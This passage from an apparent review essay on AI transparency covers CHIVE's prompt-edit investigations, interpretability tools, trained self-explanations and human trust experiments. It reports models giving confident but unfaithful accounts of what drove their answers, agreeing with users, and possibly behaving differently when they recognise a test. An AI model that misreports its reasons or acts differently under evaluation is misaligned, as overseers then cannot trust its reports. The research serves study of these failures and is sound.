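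The language model and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. An explanation that helps a language model predict another model's behaviour may therefore do little to help a person predict it, and Mayne and colleagues' results need to be repeated with human readers.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

In most of these tests, researchers chose the questions and the changes in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, started instead from odd things that models do in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

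1. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second AI model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. An AI agent suggests causes and tests each one by editing the prompt. After each edit it collects 30 new responses, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
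4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

One prompt asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies this by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. It usually worked through each step correctly but then gave a summary that contradicted those steps.

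The agent suspected the parameter names because `max` and `min` look like the limits of the result. When it renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. It then made other edits to find out which names mattered and whether anything else did.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Both names changed to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
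| Both names changed to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Only `max` changed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` changed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Request to look for bugs added | 43% |

The two names together caused most of the errors. Either name alone caused few, but another pair that suggested limits still caused many. The rest of the script made almost no difference.

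Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims for others to judge. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded claims in between. By this standard, the claim about renaming both parameters to `a` and `b` is true, and a claim about the comment would be false.

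The request to look for bugs halved the error rate, so it falls in the gap. Even so, the agent's report listed as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to seem helpful. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or missing important causes. Their tests use only the measured effects of edits as the correct answers.

### Tools that read activations gave no gain

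Karvonen and colleagues first tested whether access to a model's internals helps. Claude Opus 4.8 read a prompt, the model's response and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools on the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, which Sheshadri and colleagues had also tried; an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations; or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in prose.

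Opus's score was how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, with one of each drawn at random. Random guessing would score 50%. On claims about Gemma, Opus scored 81.4% from the text alone and between 80.8% and 81.2% with a tool. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 was the predictor, or when the claims were about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 79.3% to 65.4% with the natural-language autoencoder.

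The team includes developers of two of the three tools, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. It also repeated the Gemma test on all 4,433 claims, this time without filtering for clear and reproducible ones, and again found no gain.

The tools often described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely how they were connected. The natural-language autoencoder stated the cause for three of the 479 true claims that the researchers examined. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. Without those descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right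 answer.

Similar tools have sometimes helped auditors find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that stand out because they don't belong to the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake, however, is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, like the words `max` and `min`.

### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to write reports on their own behaviour in the style of the CHIVE agent. Five other models then read these reports and judged claims about edits.

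Before training, the models' explanations did not improve predictions. After training, they helped weaker predictors but hurt stronger ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. For example, if readers who follow an explanation are right 65% of the time, someone who would be right 55% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points by following it, but someone who would be right 75% of the time alone loses 10.

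A separate test shows that a model's confident explanation can reveal little about what influenced its answer. Users described a personal dispute and said who they thought was to blame, and the trained Qwen3-8B agreed with them. When the researchers asked why, it gave the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, but also in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, at 61% and 31%.

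Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no to a claim about an edit. Both models then predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 could as an outside observer. In another experiment, a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign in this test of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

### Why the results differ

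| Source of the explanations | Who predicted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues: 18 models on structured records | Five language models | 4 to 11 points |
| Hong and Roth: three models on general knowledge | Weaker language model | About 30 points |
| Hong and Roth: three models on general knowledge | Stronger language model | About 15 points |
| Hong and Roth: GPT-4 on general knowledge | 28 people | 2 points |
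| Karvonen and colleagues: two untrained models on unexpected behaviour | Five language models | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues: the same models after training | Five language models | Positive for weaker predictors, negative for stronger ones |

Part of the difference comes from the number of possible causes. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, a patient's record has perhaps ten features and the counterfactual changes at most two, so an explanation that mentions the important features will often cover the change. A long conversation has thousands of words, and any of them might matter. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks is one reason the results conflict. They also tested different models, with reasoning switched off.

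Another part comes from CHIVE deliberately selecting behaviour that sensible reasons don't explain. When a model acts for the reasons a sensible person would have, it can give those reasons and be right, and so can another model. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected the order to make no difference.

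The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Explanations can help people predict a model's typical decisions without helping them predict its strange ones. The strange decisions matter more for the third premise because users are least able to foresee those failures by themselves.

CHIVE has limits, most of which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only behaviour that occurs often and has a cause that someone can remove by editing the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can settle CHIVE's claims by making the edit, without needing an explanation. The researchers treat CHIVE as a stand-in for harder questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. They also barred the predictors from changing the activations, because this would come close to running the experiment. Tools that change activations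 might reveal causes that these three missed.

### What an explanation of a failure needs

An explanation lets a reader predict behaviour only if it names a cause she can recognise in a new case, and she has reason to believe it only if somebody has changed that cause and seen the behaviour change. The explanation that Gemma "sometimes misreads code" names no such cause. The parameter names and the length of the script are both possible causes that a reader could recognise, but she could not tell from a report alone which one was responsible. The experiment showed that it was the parameter names. Renaming them cut the errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, while removing the rest of the script did not reduce them.

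Developers' incident reports often leave out this step, though it is cheap for some failures. A complete CHIVE investigation costs between one and two dollars in fees for the investigating model. For the result to be useful to others, a developer would have to publish the exact change, the number of runs, and how often the failure occurred before and after. The developer should also publish the changes that had no effect, so that readers know which circumstances they can ignore.

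Someone who knows the result for `randomNum` might expect Gemma to misread other functions with misleading names, such as one that stores an average in a variable called `total`. The experiment did not test this, so the prediction is still a guess. Karvonen and colleagues also did not check whether their tested explanations improved people's predictions.

Rare failures take more testing to explain. If a failure occurs in 1% of responses, a developer needs to check about 300 responses after each edit to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once if the edit made no difference. With 30 responses, the developer would miss it 74% of the time and might wrongly announce that the edit had fixed the failure.

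## How disclosure changes what people trust

The fourth premise is that people adjust how much they rely on a system to match what they learn from a disclosure. Most experiments test explanations displayed beside a program's output, because researchers can easily show them to one group and withhold them from another. Most users learn about code and incident reports from people who have read them.

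### Explanations and stated trust

Some evidence suggests that transparency increases trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. This correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied students in an online course who had their own grades at stake. The students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for markers who were harsh, generous or unreliable. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see different amounts of information with their final grade. They rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged these ratings into a trust score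 from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Trust if the grade was over two points lower than they had given themselves | Trust if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades and how the algorithm changed them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The description closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students, but adding the original grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the bad result. But the gap closed partly because satisfied students who read the description gave lower ratings than those who hadn't (3.70 against 4.18). With only 30 to 39 students in each group, that difference may be due to chance.

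The algorithm was the same for everyone, so the differences in trust can't reflect how well it worked. The description may still have brought disappointed students' trust closer to a justified level, because earlier research had found that this kind of adjustment made peer grades about 30% more accurate. The students who saw the original grades had the most evidence, but the experiment can't show whether those who distrusted the process had found real problems or just disliked their grades.

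Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether an explanation needs any content to win trust. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got sentences that only sounded like reasons. For example, the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

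These groups are too small to be conclusive. If explanations made no difference, a gap as large as zero against four would still appear about 9% of the time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a different result in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, which asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw plausible but unfaithful explanations than when they saw none. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group with empty explanations. This is good advice whichever result holds up, because without one, researchers can't tell whether users responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

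Explanations can also lower trust in a system that works. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A classifier may correctly recognise a picture from details that no person would use.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

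To find out whether people rely on an AI system when they should, researchers have to record what people do when it is wrong. Many early experiments measured only whether an AI that explained itself helped people make better decisions, and it often did. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they compared would have done even better alone. In one study, people working alone told real hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy, people helped by the AI with 75%, and the AI alone with 87%. Anything that made people defer to this AI more often would have improved their accuracy, even if they trusted it blindly.

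Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and used an AI that was about as accurate as they were. In one task, people decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They were right 82% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage, were right 89% of the time. When the researchers also explained the answer by highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI, people were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain on book reviews or law-school admission test questions either.

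On the beer reviews and the law questions, this was because two effects cancelled out. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Suppose they raise people's accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, overall accuracy changes by 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points. Average accuracy barely changes, but people become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching them is often why an employer keeps a person in the process.

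Book reviews were a partial exception. One type of explanation improved people's accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

The confidence figures are better evidence for the fourth premise. Some participants used them to decide which answers to accept, as the tax adviser would use her error rates. One accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%, and 24 of the 409 written accounts that the researchers analysed described such a cut-off.

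In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) designed explanations that should have exposed an AI system's errors. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from 0 to 100, using each applicant's CV and the system's rating. For three applicants, the researchers had lowered the system's rating by 40%. Half the participants also saw a chart of how features such as grades and English skills had affected the rating. In one case, the chart showed that an applicant's final grade had counted heavily against her, although her CV showed that the grade was above average.

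Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their ratings differed from the system's by 27 points on average when it was inaccurate, compared with 15 when it was accurate. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than those who didn't, and felt that they understood the system better. They reported almost the same trust in it as the other participants, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

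The researchers expected the charts to help people reject bad ratings but found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs replication. They collected the data in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and people may now read explanations from AI differently.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people sort cases into categories. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person with explanations would outscore a person without them about 52.5% of the time. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was no longer statistically significant.

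Together with Atf and Lewis's result, this suggests that explanations increase trust but do little to improve decisions. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different studies and Haag did not measure trust.

### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies, with 731 people, that tested this idea. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its route. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

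In the first study, 340 people worked on small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and large (50 × 50) mazes. Without explanations, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Explanations that highlighted the route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but reduced overreliance on large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that people can solve a small maze almost as easily as they can check a route through it, whereas on a large maze checking saves a lot of work.

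A later study gave the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with these directions than with the highlighted line, though both contained the same information. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for answering correctly. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what a mistake would lose them.

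The tax adviser faces the same choice. Suppose that a wrong answer costs a caller £200, that checking always reveals and corrects an error, and that the adviser's time is worth £30 an hour. The AI system is wrong on 2% of routine questions, so accepting an answer costs £4 on average. If she needs ten minutes to look up the rule, checking costs £5, so accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong can be a reasonable decision and not a lapse of attention. If the system quotes the relevant paragraph and she can read it in two minutes, checking costs £1 and she should check. On questions about recent changes, the system is wrong 42% of the time and accepting an answer costs £84 on average, so she should check whether or not it quotes the paragraph.

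In the maze study, the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, an advantage that most explanations lack. A language model can give a smooth argument for a false answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which people treated GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and followed its advice even when it was wrong. Earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic. The paper proposes showing explanations when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that she will then read them more critically.

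Explanations from language models may work better when they point to something the reader can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased "appropriate switching" by 12%. This fits the maze results, since a reader can check a quoted clue against the question in seconds.

Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses the design its customers say they trust more could therefore end up with the worse one.

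### Trust after a failure

A developer that reports a failure usually adds an apology and a promise to its explanation. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), participants worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded to them with an explanation, an apology, a promise or a denial. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes. Denial was consistently the least effective, and the other three ended up working about equally well.

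The researchers had planned the robot's mistakes, so an apology or promise did not make the next mistake less likely. Any trust these responses won back was therefore unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, and participants who stayed wary were right. Kizilcec's students similarly regained trust in an unchanged algorithm, though they may have trusted it too little before.

Researchers would have to vary both the repairs and the reports of repairs to find out whether restored trust matches restored reliability. They could repair half of a set of faulty systems, leave the rest alone, and give some users of each kind a report that claims a repair. If those users returned to the unrepaired systems as readily as to the repaired ones, the report would have restored trust whether or not the system had been repaired.

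Users can't easily make this distinction from their own experience if the fault is rare. Failure rates from before and after the repair would help, especially if someone with no stake in the result measured them.

### Relying on people who have checked

Someone who calls a tax helpline that uses AI won't read the system's code, weights or incident reports. Disclosure can still affect her trust if somebody else reads them and she hears what they found. Her trust is then justified only as far as she has good reason to believe that person.

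The reviewer needs to know the right subject, which may not be programming. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One interviewee built models for a regional police department, including a model that predicted human trafficking at car washes. After a tip-off, officers had searched for cases at car washes, which they had hardly investigated before, so car washes dominated the few cases in the data. A reviewer who had all the code and weights but didn't know about the tip-off might have mistaken this pattern for a real one.

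Even people inside an organisation may misuse what they learn about a model. An analytics manager at a tax agency told Veale that he gave auditors only a general description of what a model was looking for. The manager feared that if auditors knew the model's factors and their weights, they would investigate according to their own idea of the model and ignore its output.

The reviewer must also be independent, since someone who depends on the developer for money or future access has a reason to soften her conclusions. Even METR's unpaid investigators admitted that worries about future access had influenced some of their wording.

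Finally, she has to be free to publish bad news. A favourable report is reassuring only if she would have published an unfavourable one had she found a fault. Suppose that one in five systems of a certain kind has a serious fault, that a good reviewer finds 80% of such faults, and that she never raises a false alarm. The value of a favourable report then depends on how it came about:

| What lies behind the favourable report | Chance that the system still has a serious fault |
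|---|---|
| A good reviewer, who publishes whatever she finds | 4.8% |
| A poor reviewer, who finds only 20% of faults | 16.7% |
| A good reviewer, who gives a favourable report half the times she finds a fault | 13.0% |
| Five good reviewers working separately, where the developer publishes only a favourable report | 14.4% |

In the last case, nobody has lied. If a system is faulty, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five reviewers misses the fault, and the developer can publish that reviewer's report and keep quiet about the others. Developers could prevent this suspicion by announcing each review before it starts and committing to publish the result. A caller can understand this commitment without understanding the review.

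### Does trust require transparency?

Philosophers disagree about how much of this depends on transparency in the first place. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Transparency is necessary for trust.
2. Deep learning is opaque, and current methods of explaining it do little to make it clearer to most people.
3. AI is part of a larger system of people, institutions and technology, and people's trust in AI depends on that system.
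4. Making this larger system more trustworthy is therefore a better way to increase trust in AI.

The first step seems too strong, because people trust many things they can't see into. Few patients know how aspirin works. Published trials of aspirin could count as a form of transparency, but that makes the claim weaker. Trust would then require only evidence of what a system does, such as the tax adviser's two error rates, and not access to how it works.

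The third step is more plausible, but callers who can't judge an AI system may be no better at judging the agency that approved it. They do have some advantages with an agency, though, because it has a history, rivals who will publicise its mistakes, and officials who can lose their jobs.

O'Neill disputed a different assumption, that more disclosure leads to more trust. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she observed that trust in Britain seemed to have fallen while openness had increased. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing more can leave people with more information than they can sort or assess. In her view, people need evidence they can judge for themselves in order to place their trust well.

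This is compatible with von Eschenbach's view, since transparency could be necessary for trust but not sufficient. But O'Neill's point has more practical consequences, and the maze experiments support it. The highlighted line and the written directions showed the same route, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with the highlighted line, which they could check at a glance.

A third view is that complete transparency would make trust unnecessary. Trust involves a risk that the other party will fail, so someone who has verified everything has nothing left to trust. O'Neill similarly said that nobody needs to take it on trust that 5 × 11 = 55.

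Checking an AI system reduces the number of things people have to take on trust, which is valuable even though the number rarely reaches zero in computing. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can establish which model produced an answer, so the customer no longer has to trust the provider about that. She still has to trust that the answer is correct and that the program checking the proof works. Even if she reads that program's source code, she has to trust the compiler that built it, because Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source.

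In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford doubt the value of looking inside a system and list ten limits of transparency. For example, people can see a system's parts without understanding how they work together, and the system may change after they have looked. Disclosure may also achieve little if nobody can make the developer change anything, and it can leave individuals to protect themselves. They recommend studying how software, people and institutions act together instead of only looking inside the software.

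Busuioc and colleagues point out that journalists and campaigners can read disclosures on the public's behalf, which answers the worry about individuals but not the one about power. A better reply is that most of these limits are reasons to combine disclosure with other measures rather than do without it. In the New York DNA case, the defence needed both the code and a judge who could order the laboratory to hand it over.
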